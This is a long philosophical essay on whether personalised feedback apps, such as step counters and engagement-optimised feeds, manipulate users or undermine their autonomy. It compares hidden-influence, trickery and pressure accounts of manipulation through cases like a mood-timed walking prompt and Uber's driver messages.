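# When personalised app feedback undermines autonomy: manipulation, nudging and self-regulation

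## Feedback apps, autonomy and kinds of influence

Feedback apps, such as fitness trackers, sleep apps, social media feeds and coaching apps, measure something a person does and send back personalised feedback, meaning information, scores, goals or prompts that the app selects using data about that user. Companies usually advertise the health versions as a way to take control of one's own life. Owens and Cribb (2017) examined this claim for wearable devices in *‘My Fitbit Thinks I Can Do Better!’*. They grant that step counts and prompts can help people think about their health and stick to their decisions. They also argue that the devices carry the values of the companies that build them, and that a user may end up following those values instead of her own. Much of the dispute about feedback apps concerns how to tell these two outcomes apart.

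An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A woman uses a step-counting app. It is 8 pm and she has walked 6,200 steps. The app could send her any of five messages:

1. **The plain score.** "6,200 of 10,000."
2. **The pre-set goal.** "Your goal today is 10,000 steps." The app came with that number. She has never chosen it, though she can change it in the settings.
3. **The streak warning.** "Your streak ends at midnight. You're about to let your team down."
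4. **The mood-timed prompt.** "A short walk would do you good." The wording is harmless. The app sends it at this moment because its model predicts that she is feeling low and is likely to comply.
5. **The optimiser's message.** The wording could be almost anything. Software tried many messages on many users and chose this one because it raises app use, for reasons nobody has examined.

All of these are plausible. Owens and Cribb mention a diet app, Forksy, that let users have friends monitor what they ate and comment on poor choices, much like the streak warning. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes how Uber's app reminded drivers of their progress towards an earnings goal when they tried to log off. It also recounts a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about detecting, in real time, when teenage users felt stressed,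 anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used that information to target advertisements at them.

### Who sets each step of the loop

Engineers describe a thermostat as a feedback loop with four steps. Someone sets a goal (20 degrees), a thermometer measures the temperature, the device compares the two, and the heating corrects the difference. Psychologists apply the same scheme to people and call it control theory. *Using Feedback to Promote Physical Activity* gives the example of people who aim for 10,000 steps a day, check their behaviour against that goal, notice a gap, and act to shrink it.

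On this theory, bad news should work better than good news. A user who learns that she has fallen short should walk more, while one who learns that she has beaten the goal should carry on as before or ease off, since she now knows that she can reach it with less effort. So whoever sets the goal also decides which scores count as bad news. For example, 6,200 steps at 8 pm is short of a 10,000-step goal but just above a 6,000-step one.

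Feedback apps differ in who sets the goals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mobile Devices and Weight Loss* found some programmes that pre-set the goals and others in which participants chose both the goals and their difficulty. In *Taking Healthy Steps*, a trial of a walking programme for American veterans with chronic lung disease, algorithms used each person's uploaded step counts to set individual walking goals, which rose gradually.

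Goals also have levels. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* separates a long-term goal (better health), a short-term goal (10,000 steps today) and an action (one particular walk), with each serving the one above it. The woman with 6,200 steps may want better health wholeheartedly, never have thought about the number 10,000, and be entirely free to decide about tonight's walk, so the question of whether her goal is her own needs a separate answer at each level.

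The other steps also involve choices, though these are easier to miss. The designers of a step counter have decided to measure steps, so an hour's swim may add nothing. They have also decided whether to compare her count with a fixed number, with yesterday's count or with her friends' counts, and to cut off the day's count at midnight. The design can influence even the correction, which she carries out herself. She could close the gap by walking more or by lowering the goal, but if the app buries the option to lower the goal three menus deep, she is much more likely to walk more.

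The optimiser's message involves a second loop, whose goal is app use. The optimiser measures how often people open the app, compares one message with another, and corrects by sending more of whichever did better. In this loop the optimiser, not the woman, regulates her behaviour.

### Autonomy

To be autonomous is to govern oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out two conditions into which philosophers commonly divide autonomy. The first is competence, which means that a person can think rationally, control herself and weigh her choices without, for instance, systematically deceiving herself. The second is authenticity, which means that, on reflection, she accepts the aims and reasons she acts on as her own. A person can lack autonomy in one area and keep it in others. A smoker who cannot quit may govern the rest of her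 life well, and an app could likewise weaken a person's autonomy about walking without affecting it elsewhere.

The mood-timed prompt raises a worry about competence, since the app picks an hour when she may be worse at weighing things up. The pre-set goal raises a worry about endorsement, since she can think clearly about how to reach 10,000 without ever having asked whether she wants to.

Endorsement has proved hard to define. If endorsing a desire only means acknowledging it as part of oneself, an addict can endorse her addiction. If it means approving of the desire, then people lack autonomy wherever they have a trait they dislike, which seems too strict. There is also a regress, because manipulation may taint a person's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. Those judgments would then need checking, and so would the checks. The usual reply is to require that the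 reflection itself be free of distorting influences. That is reasonable, but it requires an account of which influences distort, which is much of what a theory of manipulation is supposed to provide.

Another objection is that hardly anybody reviews each motive before acting on it. Susser and colleagues accept this and weaken the condition, requiring only that people can in principle reflect on their motives and endorse them, not that they do so every time. An evening walk taken out of habit meets this weaker condition.

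The essayist David Sedaris, whom Owens and Cribb quote at length, is a good hard case. He would come back to his hotel with 12,000 steps on his Fitbit and go out for another 3,000. Eventually he was walking 60,000 steps a day, about twenty-five miles. When the device stopped working he felt "a great sense of freedom", but five hours later he ordered a replacement by express delivery.

Whether Sedaris was governing himself depends on the account of autonomy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes several. On a coherentist account, a person is autonomous if his motives fit with his own higher-order attitudes, such as his view of which desires he wants to act on. Even an addict governs himself on this view if he has no objection to his addiction. So if Sedaris was content to be a man who walks twenty-five miles a day, he was autonomous, however strong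 the urge. On a reasons-responsive account, his autonomy depends on whether a good reason to stop, such as a bad knee, would have overcome the urge. On a third family of accounts, it depends on whether he could step back, reason about the habit and change it in light of his conclusions. People can be wrong, on these accounts, about whether they are really reasoning, and therefore about whether they govern themselves.

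Owens and Cribb also argue for a broader notion of autonomy that includes real opportunities to act. A user with two jobs and no safe street to walk on gains little from learning that she is 3,800 steps short, and the message may make her anxious. This broader notion is very important for judging what wearables do for public health, but it is less useful for distinguishing the five messages, because her opportunities to walk are the same whichever one she receives.

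### Feeling free

Perceived autonomy is the extent to which people report that their actions are freely chosen and their own. Psychologists usually measure it by questionnaire, often within self-determination theory, which treats the sense of acting by one's own choice as a basic psychological need. People can report high autonomy when their actual autonomy is low, or the reverse.

Magicians have long exploited one of these directions. Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015), in *Influencing choice without awareness*, had a professional magician approach people on campuses and streets in Vancouver, flip through a deck of cards in about half a second, and ask each person to pick a card by eye. He showed one card for longer than the rest, so it was probably the only one they could see clearly. Of the 105 people, 103 picked that card, and 91% of those said they had felt free to choose any card.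 Some gave reasons for their choice that could not have been right. Eight said they chose the card for its bright colour, and people gave this reason even when the card was black.

Several participants mentioned feeling nervous or pressured, so a few may have told the magician what he wanted to hear, though the results held when he changed his manner or an assistant asked the questions. A more important limit is that the choice of card matters little to participants. People might notice much more when the choice concerns their evening or their body. Olson and colleagues also distinguish card forcing from nudges, which leave the choice objectively free. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often app users are mistaken about their own freedom, but it does show that nearly everyone in a sample can sincerely report a free choice and be wrong.

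The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described the opposite case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains that he called the experience of being unable to will anything else "volitional necessity". He thought this experience was compatible with self-government and was the best indication of where a person stands. Suppose the woman with 6,200 steps has a sick child upstairs. She cannot bring herself to go out, and if a questionnaire asked whether she felt she had a choice that evening, she would say no. Yet staying in expresses what she cares about most. A philosopher who thinks autonomy requires the ability to change one's mind might ask whether she would go out if the child were asleep and a grandparent were in the house. She probably would, so she governs herself on that view too, despite her low score on the questionnaire.

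Questionnaires about apps are still useful, because how people experience an influence is evidence about it, and feeling pushed around is unpleasant in itself. But an app could increase perceived autonomy without changing actual autonomy, for instance by adding "it's up to you" to every message.

### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

Rational persuasion means influencing people by offering what one takes to be good reasons. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. A threat coerces only if it leaves the target no acceptable alternative. Susser and colleagues point out that persuasion and coercion, though morally very different, are both usually out in the open. A person facing an argument or a threat generally knows it. Manipulation is usually placed somewhere between the two, as influence that is neither rational persuasion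 nor coercion.

Nudging is defined by how options are presented, so it does not sit on the same line. A nudge changes the presentation in a way that predictably shifts what people choose, without removing options or changing costs much. *What Is a Nudge?* gives the standard example from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea: putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Engelen and Schmidt, in *The Ethics of Nudging*, likewise contrast nudges with incentives and coercion. A nudge therefore cannot be coercive, but it can overlap with persuasion (a clear nutrition label) and perhaps with manipulation. A standard disputed case is a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation and quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate.

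None of the five messages is coercion. An employer who threatened to sack her for missing 10,000 steps would come much closer. The plain score looks most like persuasion because it gives her a true and relevant fact, although someone still chose which fact. The pre-set goal is a default, the option that takes effect if the user does nothing, and defaults are a standard example of nudges. The streak warning works through guilt and her teammates' opinion of her. The mood-timed prompt closely resembles an example from Susser and colleagues, in which a psychiatrist advertises to people suspected of having depression only at the hours when they are thought to be at their worst. They would condemn that as manipulative. The optimiser's message is hard to classify until somebody finds out why it works.

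The scheme also leaves out some kinds of influence, such as incentives. Some health insurers lower the price of a plan for customers who record exercise on a tracker. This discount is neither an argument nor a threat, and it is not a nudge because it changes the price. Few people would call it manipulation merely because it fits no other category.

### Two questions about manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates two questions that people conflate in everyday talk. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong.

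How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is wrong. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. Then a man who wears a good suit to a job interview has wronged the interviewer. Hardly anyone believes this, so at least one of the two claims must be rejected. Most theorists look for a narrower definition, and the main candidates are hidden influence, induced mistakes, pressure, and indifference to whether the target has good reasons.

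Few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. On another view, there is only a presumption against manipulation, which disappears in some cases, leaving nothing to outweigh.

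Harm does not fully explain why manipulation is wrong. Suppose the mood-timed prompt works, and the woman walks, feels better and sleeps well. Many people would still object to how the app got her to walk. Susser and colleagues think the objection is about autonomy, and that manipulation damages the process of deciding, even when the outcome is good and even when the aim was hers from the start.

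The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that a manipulated person still makes her own choice and that an autonomous person would not reject every manipulative influence, since much courtship depends on such influence. Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that false beliefs and pressure make people worse at achieving their chosen ends, which is a loss of autonomy in one reasonable sense. They also have to explain the case of Tonya, whose friend seems to protect her autonomous decision. They could answer that he undermines her autonomy for an evening but supports it in the longer run. The same could be true of the mood-timed prompt if the woman had asked the app to catch her on bad evenings. If she had never asked, the comparison with Tonya is much weaker.

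Others give different accounts of what makes manipulation wrong. Claudia Mills describes manipulators as indifferent to whether a reason is good or bad, as long as it moves the person. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself, and argues that wrongful cases infringe some separate right. Applied to the mood-timed prompt, her view would shift attention from the nudge itself to whether the company had any right to infer the woman's mood from her data.

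The optimiser's message shows why it helps to keep the two questions apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out notifications and keeps those that increase engagement. It may well settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. One can answer the identification question by saying that manipulation needs no intention, that it does need intention and so this is not manipulation, that this is manipulation in a looser sense, or that the designers manipulated through carelessness. Whichever answer is right, the woman may have opened the app four times that evening for reasons she would not endorse, and her loss of autonomy is the same.

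## Manipulation as hidden influence

The best-known definition of manipulation in writing about digital technology is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend this definition at length in *Online Manipulation*. On their view, to manipulate people is to influence their decisions deliberately, in a way they are not aware of and could not easily discover if they tried. Online manipulators usually find and target weak points in someone's decision-making, such as a bias, a fear or a bad time of day.

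### Why hiddenness might be the key

A woman who hands her purse to an armed robber knows why she is doing it, and so does someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument. But a manipulator interferes with how the target decides, so the target often can't explain her actions afterwards. Susser and colleagues write that manipulated people feel played, whereas people who have been coerced feel used.

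Susser and colleagues argue that awareness matters so much because a person who knows that somebody is trying to influence her can discount the influence, resist it, or decide to go along with it. In their example, a man loves martinis but should not drink. One group of friends, who don't want to drink alone, parade martinis in front of him until he gives in. Another group know that he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them, without telling him why. He reads the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues say that only the second group manipulated him, even though they led him to the better decision, and one he already agreed with.

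This result makes the definition useful for health apps, which mostly steer people towards things they want anyway, such as walking more and sleeping better. If manipulation had to lead people towards worse decisions, most of this steering could never count as manipulation, however sneaky it was.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to pin down. If governments put graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, must they also explain the psychology that makes the warnings work? Susser and colleagues think not, because an ordinary smoker can guess roughly why the pictures are there and what they are supposed to do. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the influence would be hidden in their sense. They count an influence as hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can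 usually rely on.

They also treat "manipulate" as a success word, like "deceive". Someone who lies without fooling anybody has not deceived anybody, and likewise an attempt to manipulate a person fails unless it affects their decision-making. This makes individual cases very hard to prove, because an outsider would need to know both what the influencer intended and what the target was thinking. So they mostly judge manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Such practices are hidden, exploit a vulnerability and target particular people, though only the hiddenness is strictly necessary. Close targeting makes a practice more likely to work and therefore more worrying.

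### Teenagers, drivers and the evening prompt

Susser and colleagues take their clearest case of manipulation from the leaked Facebook document about teenagers' moods. An advertiser using such information would reach a teenager at a moment of insecurity, and few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement just then. Susser and colleagues call this practice manipulative beyond doubt, whether or not Facebook ever engaged in it.

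Uber's practices are more mixed. Uber classes its drivers as independent contractors, so it says it cannot simply order them to work. Its interests also differ from theirs, because it wants plenty of cars on the road and low fares, while drivers earn more when cars are scarce and prices surge. Susser and colleagues consider three of the ways in which it has tried to keep drivers working:

- **Heat maps of demand.** These mixed current demand with predicted demand, so a driver could head for a price surge that never came. Susser and colleagues judge them clearly manipulative.
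- **Automatic queuing.** The app lined up the next ride before the current one had ended, leaving drivers little time to decide whether to carry on. Drivers could see perfectly well what was going on, so this was pressure but not obviously manipulation.
- **Messages at log-off.** A driver who tried to stop might read that she was $10 away from making $330. This played on people's well-documented weakness for reaching goals, even arbitrary ones, but it was neither hidden nor closely targeted, so they judge it not manipulative.

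They then change the log-off case. Suppose the earnings goals tracked the driver's bills instead of being arbitrary, so that the messages arrived when she was desperate for money, and she did not know about the tracking. Manipulation would then be a real worry.

The mood-timed prompt is very similar. The woman with 6,200 steps reads "A short walk would do you good". She knows that the app sends her prompts, but not that it sent this one because its model predicted that she was feeling low and likely to comply. On this account, an influence can be hidden even if the person knows about part of it. Susser and colleagues describe a manager who threatens to sack her sales staff, though she has no power to do so. The staff know that she is influencing them, but they are wrong about how.

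The woman could not easily find out the real reason the message came at 8 pm. The obvious explanation is that the day is nearly over and she is 3,800 steps short, and this would stop her looking for another. A line in the privacy policy saying that the company sends prompts "at the best time for you" would hardly help, since she would have no reason to think that "best" meant "when you are low". Susser and colleagues point out that telling people only that they are targets doesn't neutralise manipulation, because they would also need to know who is influencing them, by what strategy and why.

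The mood-timed prompt meets the test because it is hidden, exploits a vulnerability, and targets one person. It would still be manipulative if she enjoyed the walk, or even if she would have gone out anyway, because the complaint is about how she came to decide. If the app had written "You seem low tonight, and a walk might help", the same timing would not be manipulative, though she might well find the message creepy. Researchers have run experiments on disclosed nudges to study whether this kind of openness makes a prompt less effective.

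This verdict faces two difficulties. The first is that Susser and colleagues require the influence to be hidden intentionally. A company that secretly planned to target users when they felt worst would clearly qualify. A team that built the timing feature and never thought about explaining it is a harder case, and the optimiser's message, whose mechanism nobody chose or understands, probably falls outside the definition.

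The other difficulty is that what counts as hidden depends on what people normally assume. If everybody came to believe that apps time their prompts by mood, the woman would no longer assume that reminders follow the clock, and the same prompt might stop being hidden. It would be odd if a company could make its practice less manipulative just by waiting for its competitors to copy it. Susser and colleagues could answer that a general suspicion of apps would not tell her whether tonight's message was timed to her mood. That seems right, but it means that she needs to know quite a lot before an influence stops being hidden.

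### Influence in plain sight

There are counterexamples in both directions. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, mentions a nurse who assists at an operation. The patient may never notice what the nurse does, but nobody would call the nurse manipulative, so unnoticed influence is not enough for manipulation. The example is only a minor problem for Susser and colleagues' account, because the nurse isn't trying to hide anything. But it shows that they must keep the requirement of intention, even though that requirement makes the optimiser's message a difficult case for them.

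Overt manipulation is a much bigger problem for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent can hardly fail to notice the nagging or its purpose. Klenk borrows another example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt. Barnhill thinks a guilt trip like this can be blatant and still be manipulative.

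Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire, an expert on targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children. If Klenk is right that the advertisers are manipulating her, then knowing about an influence does not always give a person control over it, which is what the martini example was supposed to show.

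Susser and colleagues have a reply to the counterexample of blatant guilt trips. They argue that if Janice cannot resist, her father has coerced her. If she can resist but doesn't, she has only acted on a bad reason, and the decision is still hers.

Classifying open manipulation as coercion does little to defend the view that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) argues that open manipulation usually can't be coercion. If it were, an unfaithful husband could escape all blame by showing that somebody had openly seduced him. Cohen also mentions drug companies that send attractive, attentive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, and the visits still work well enough for the companies to keep paying for them. It would be absurd to say that the representatives coerced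 the doctors.

The remaining possibility is persuasion by bad reasons. In another of Cohen's examples, a mother reminds her adult daughter how hard it was to bring her up, and asks, "how can you do this to me?" The daughter's decision is trivial and none of her mother's business. She sees through the remark at once but gives way anyway. It is strange to call this persuasion by a bad reason, since the daughter doesn't think her mother has given her a reason. Susser and colleagues would do better to put guilt trips in a further category of open pressure, separate from persuasion, coercion and manipulation, which would be consistent with their theory.

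A drawback of that answer is that it departs from how most people use the word "manipulative". The streak warning, with its line about letting the team down, would not be manipulative, because the woman can see what the message is meant to do. A user who called it manipulative would be using the wrong word, even if she was right to be annoyed.

Klenk raises a more theoretical objection. Suppose a car salesman tries to appeal to a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine what her colleagues would think if they saw her in that car, and she spots the trick. If manipulation has to be hidden, he has not manipulated her. Klenk thinks this makes too much depend on the victim, who might see through a trick by luck. The requirement also suggests that victims could have a duty to be more alert, and that governments should educate the public instead of restraining companies.

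This objection is weaker than the one about guilt trips. A liar whom nobody believes has deceived nobody, but has still lied and deserves blame. Likewise, the salesman engaged in a manipulative practice even though it failed. Susser and colleagues themselves say that attempted covertness is central to manipulation. They also recommend collecting less personal data as well as promoting awareness, so they do not leave users to look after themselves.

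### Hiding the intention instead

Another way to save the definition is to say that the manipulator's intention is hidden, even if the influence is obvious. Bělohrad (2019) argues in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Whitfield (2020) offers a weaker version in *On the concept of political manipulation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whitfield requires only that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them plausibly deny those intentions.

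This works well for many cases. Iago wants Othello to believe that he is a loyal friend. In one of Whitfield's own examples, a lobbying group prints its marketing material to look like utility bills so that people will pay attention to it. The recipient can see the letter but misunderstands what the sender is trying to do.

It doesn't work for the nagging teenager, who wants a phone and says so. Bělohrad, whom Cohen quotes, also argues that the test is whether the manipulator could be fully explicit about the manipulation and still succeed, not whether a victim can see through manipulation that still works. A mother who announced "I am now going to make you feel guilty so that you'll change your plans" would probably fail. Cohen answers that this is the wrong test, because the daughter can know all this without her mother saying it. He adds that some manipulation still works when announced,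 and gives the example of placebo pills that help patients even when doctors tell them what the pills are. That example is not very convincing, since few people would call an honestly described pill manipulative. The teenager is a better example, because "I'm going to keep asking until you buy it" is entirely explicit, and saying it may even make the nagging more effective.

If manipulation requires a hidden intention rather than a hidden influence, the verdict on the mood-timed prompt depends on what "intention" covers. Suppose the company sincerely wants its users to walk more and says so openly. If "intention" means only the final goal, the company has hidden nothing and the prompt is not manipulative. It would be manipulative only if the company's real aim were something else, such as keeping her subscription. If "intention" also covers the plan for reaching the goal, the company is hiding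 its plan to catch her at a low moment, and the verdict is the same as it was for hidden influence. On Whitfield's version, the harmless wording matters because a company can easily deny having meant anything special by a message that any coach might send at any hour.

The broader reading of "intention" therefore classifies the mood-timed prompt more plausibly. But the nagging teenager hides neither the goal nor the plan, so even on this reading the account does not cover nagging. Hidden influence looks like a good account of one important kind of manipulation, which includes the mood-timed prompt, but a poor account of manipulation in general.

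### From manipulation to lost autonomy

Even if the prompt is manipulative, does it follow that the woman has lost some autonomy? Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, think that Susser and colleagues assume so without good grounds. They set out the argument like this:

1. Online technologies influence human users.
2. Online technologies are manipulative.
3. If an influence is manipulative, it undermines autonomy.
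4. So online technologies undermine autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock accept the first premise, set aside some doubts about the second, and reject the third. Their version of the second premise is broader than the view of Susser and colleagues, who do not consider several of Uber's practices manipulative. The premise can easily be fixed by referring to particular manipulative practices instead of online technologies in general, but the argument still needs the third premise.

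That premise could mean that manipulation usually undermines autonomy, or that it always does. Klenk and Hancock illustrate the difference with bottles and bachelors. Most bottles may be plastic, but one has to check a particular bottle to know whether it is, whereas anyone who knows a man is a bachelor already knows he is unmarried. They think Susser and colleagues treat lost autonomy as part of the concept of manipulation, just as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor.

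They mistakenly say that Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influence that stops people slowing down and reflecting. In the original, the remark about slowing down describes the effect of nutrition labels. Their reading is probably right even without this evidence, because Susser and colleagues do say that manipulation always carries a harm, and that the fundamental harm is to a person's autonomy in deciding.

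Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped their choices, and gives them chances to reflect and change course. It bases this feedback on the user's own motives and on what its algorithm classes as good reasons, such as reasons for eating healthily. Cordula uses the app eagerly. She stops seeing several old friends, because those friendships now seem merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon instead. She is happy with this, since she prefers being fully autonomous to her former life.

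According to Klenk and Hancock, Cordula is autonomous on both leading accounts they consider. She can assess her motives against everything else she believes and wants, and adjust them accordingly. She also responds to a wide range of reasons for and against her actions. But Klenk and Hancock have a nagging sense that she has handed over too much of her life to the app, and that it is manipulating her. If so, a person can be manipulated while being fully autonomous.

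A defender of the hidden-influence account can deny that the app manipulates Cordula, because everything Klenk and Hancock describe happens in the open. Johannes wants users to break with convention, the app tells them when convention may be influencing them, and Cordula signed up for exactly that. The case therefore can't show that manipulation, in the hidden-influence sense, leaves autonomy intact. One might still worry that Cordula has become dependent on the app or that she will miss her friends, but those are different worries. For the case to work against Susser and colleagues, Klenk and Hancock would have to add a hidden influence. For instance, the algorithm might secretly choose evenings when she was irritable to bring up her friends' faults. She would then be manipulated, but it would also be much less clear that she was autonomous.

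A better counterexample is Susser and colleagues' own case of the man who read about the calories in alcohol. Their condition for autonomy requires only that he could, on reflection, explain roughly what moved him and endorse it. He can easily do this: he abstained because he worries about his weight and alcohol is fattening, which is true and which he already believed. He just can't explain why the articles turned up that day. Susser and colleagues say that he would feel manipulated if he found out, and perhaps he would. But if autonomy required knowing why each piece of information had reached us, hardly anyone would ever be autonomous. It seems better to say that his friends manipulated him but that he lost little or no autonomy.

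Klenk and Hancock also give a more general argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about Cordula. Suppose a person endorses eating more healthily. We can ask how she came to endorse it, whether her grounds for endorsing it were her own, how she came by those grounds, and so on indefinitely. Manipulation might have occurred at any point. If an account of autonomy required this whole history to be free of manipulation, nobody would count as autonomous, so any reasonable account must count some manipulated people as autonomous.

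This regress argument shows that past manipulation is compatible with present autonomy, which is less than they need. If parents trick a boy of eight into piano lessons and he grows up to love playing, he plays autonomously at forty. But the trick may still have undermined his autonomy at the time, as Susser and colleagues can maintain.

The claim that manipulation usually reduces autonomy still holds, and it is enough for judging an app if the assessment also examines how the particular influence works. Whether or not manipulation always reduces autonomy, there is a specific reason to expect the mood-timed prompt to do so, because the app picks an hour when the woman may be worse at weighing things up.

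Klenk and Hancock draw a similar lesson and call for empirical work, especially on the experiences that lead people to feel that technology has compromised their autonomy. Such work is worth doing, but it would mostly measure perceived autonomy, which is least informative when influence is hidden. Nearly all of the magician's volunteers in Vancouver took the card he meant them to take, yet most reported that they had chosen freely.

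### Does the target still choose?

Sarah Buss also disputes the link between manipulation and autonomy, because manipulators normally leave their targets to make their own choices. In a 2005 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she concludes that the duty not to manipulate people has little to do with the value of autonomy. The mood-timed prompt, for example, doesn't force the woman out of the house. She reads it, thinks a walk sounds nice, and puts on her shoes.

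This is true, but it settles the matter only if autonomy is all or nothing. Susser and colleagues agree that manipulation rarely takes over a decision completely, and they describe even autonomous people as only part authors of their lives. Someone who buys a used car after the seller has wound back the mileage has made a choice, but she had less control over what she was choosing than she thought.

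The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses, accepts that manipulated people keep their ability to respond to reasons. He argues that manipulation is objectionable because manipulators use that ability for their own ends. If Renzo is right, the target can have a serious complaint even though, as Buss observes, the target still chooses.

The hidden-influence account also deals rather well with many of the romantic cases behind Buss's other claim, that an autonomous person would accept some manipulation. People on dates expect each other to dress up, show off a little and pretend to be less eager than they are, so these tactics aren't hidden in the relevant sense. Secretly reading the other person's diary would be hidden, and few people would be glad to discover that a suitor had done it. Buss's argument has more force against broader definitions,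 on which ordinary charm counts as manipulation.

Some manipulation seems to leave people more autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the hypothetical case of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own beliefs. Defenders of the link can answer, as they did about Tonya, that the teacher reduced the student's autonomy in choosing the class but increased it overall. This explains why the manipulation might be justified and why honest persuasion would have been better. The reply won't satisfy people who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to increase it later.

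The mood-timed prompt is less likely than the class to bring this kind of benefit. It might do so if regular walks lifted the woman out of low moods in which she found it hard to think clearly. But the harm also recurs, because each prompt steers her again. Susser and colleagues say that even a kind manipulator makes people opaque to themselves, and compare this to a lifelong bad habit that vanishes one day for no apparent reason. After a year of prompts, the woman may well think she has become someone who gets herself out of the house on bad evenings. If the company then switched the feature off, she would stop going and not know why.

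## Manipulation as induced mistake or pressure

The streak warning is not manipulative under the hidden-influence account, though many people would say it is. Two older families of theory explain why they might be right. In one, manipulators trick people into some kind of mistake, and in the other, they put people under pressure that falls short of coercion.

### Levers of belief, desire and emotion

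The simplest trickery theory equates manipulation with deception. In 1980 the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what its targets would otherwise have wanted. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, objects that some standard examples don't seem to deceive anybody. The "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential campaign showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds nothing deceptive in this appeal to fear. (One could quibble that the insinuation was deceptive if the people who made the advertisement didn't believe it.)

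Noggle (1996) gave a broader theory earlier, in *Manipulative Actions*. He compares a manipulator to someone operating a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to the decision. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and make important things stand out. On this view, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers further from these settings than they already are.

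Lying is the obvious way to manipulate someone's beliefs, but a manipulator can also use true statements to draw attention to facts that don't matter or to hide the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones.

As an example of manipulation through desire, Noggle uses a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, the students gave him a desire to move without giving him any reason to. Temptation also works through desire. Suppose a woman thinks she should be asleep by midnight, and the designers of a feed agree with her, but they have it offer her one more video because they know she will find it hard to refuse. She can end up watching it without believing anything false.

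The emotional lever is the relevant one for the streak warning, and Noggle's best example of it is a case of sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, but he wants Chinese food again and Gretel wants Lebanese, so he sulks. He wants her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves when it is her turn to choose. He isn't trying to change her mind about any fact, and she already knew what he wanted.

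On this account, appealing to someone's emotions is not always manipulative. If someone describes starving children vividly to make a listener feel the sympathy he thinks their suffering deserves, he influences her feelings without manipulating her. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. The same technique can therefore be manipulation or honest counsel, depending on whether the influencer intends the listener to feel what he thinks the situation warrants.

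Noggle's account changes some verdicts. The friends who left out articles about calories probably did not manipulate the martini drinker, because the articles were accurate and the friends thought he ought to pay attention to them. The mood-timed prompt may not be manipulative either, if the company sincerely believes the woman has most reason to take a walk. The app relies on her low mood but does not make it worse. This result is uncomfortable, and it is a reason not to reject the hidden-influence account just because it misses guilt trips.

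### Whose standards count?

An influencer and a target can disagree about what is true, relevant or worth feeling guilty about, so the ideal settings of the levers depend on which standards are used. Noggle considers three options: the target's standards, the influencer's, and the correct standards, whatever they are.

He chooses the influencer's. His main reason is the parallel with lying, since a person lies by asserting what she disbelieves, even if it is true. He also thinks that people should be able to tell whether they are breaking a rule against manipulation. They can know whether they are trying to lead someone astray, but they may have no idea what the correct amount of jealousy is. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* mentions that this approach also has the advantage of avoiding long-running debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality.

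One of Noggle's footnotes shows how the influencer's standards can matter even when the target is pleased. Two people at dinner are competing for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who often muses aloud about his work, which the third person finds tiresome. His rival mentions a new finding in his field, knowing that it will set him off. The finding is real and he is grateful to hear about it, but she has manipulated him because she meant to distract him from what she regards as the purpose of the evening.

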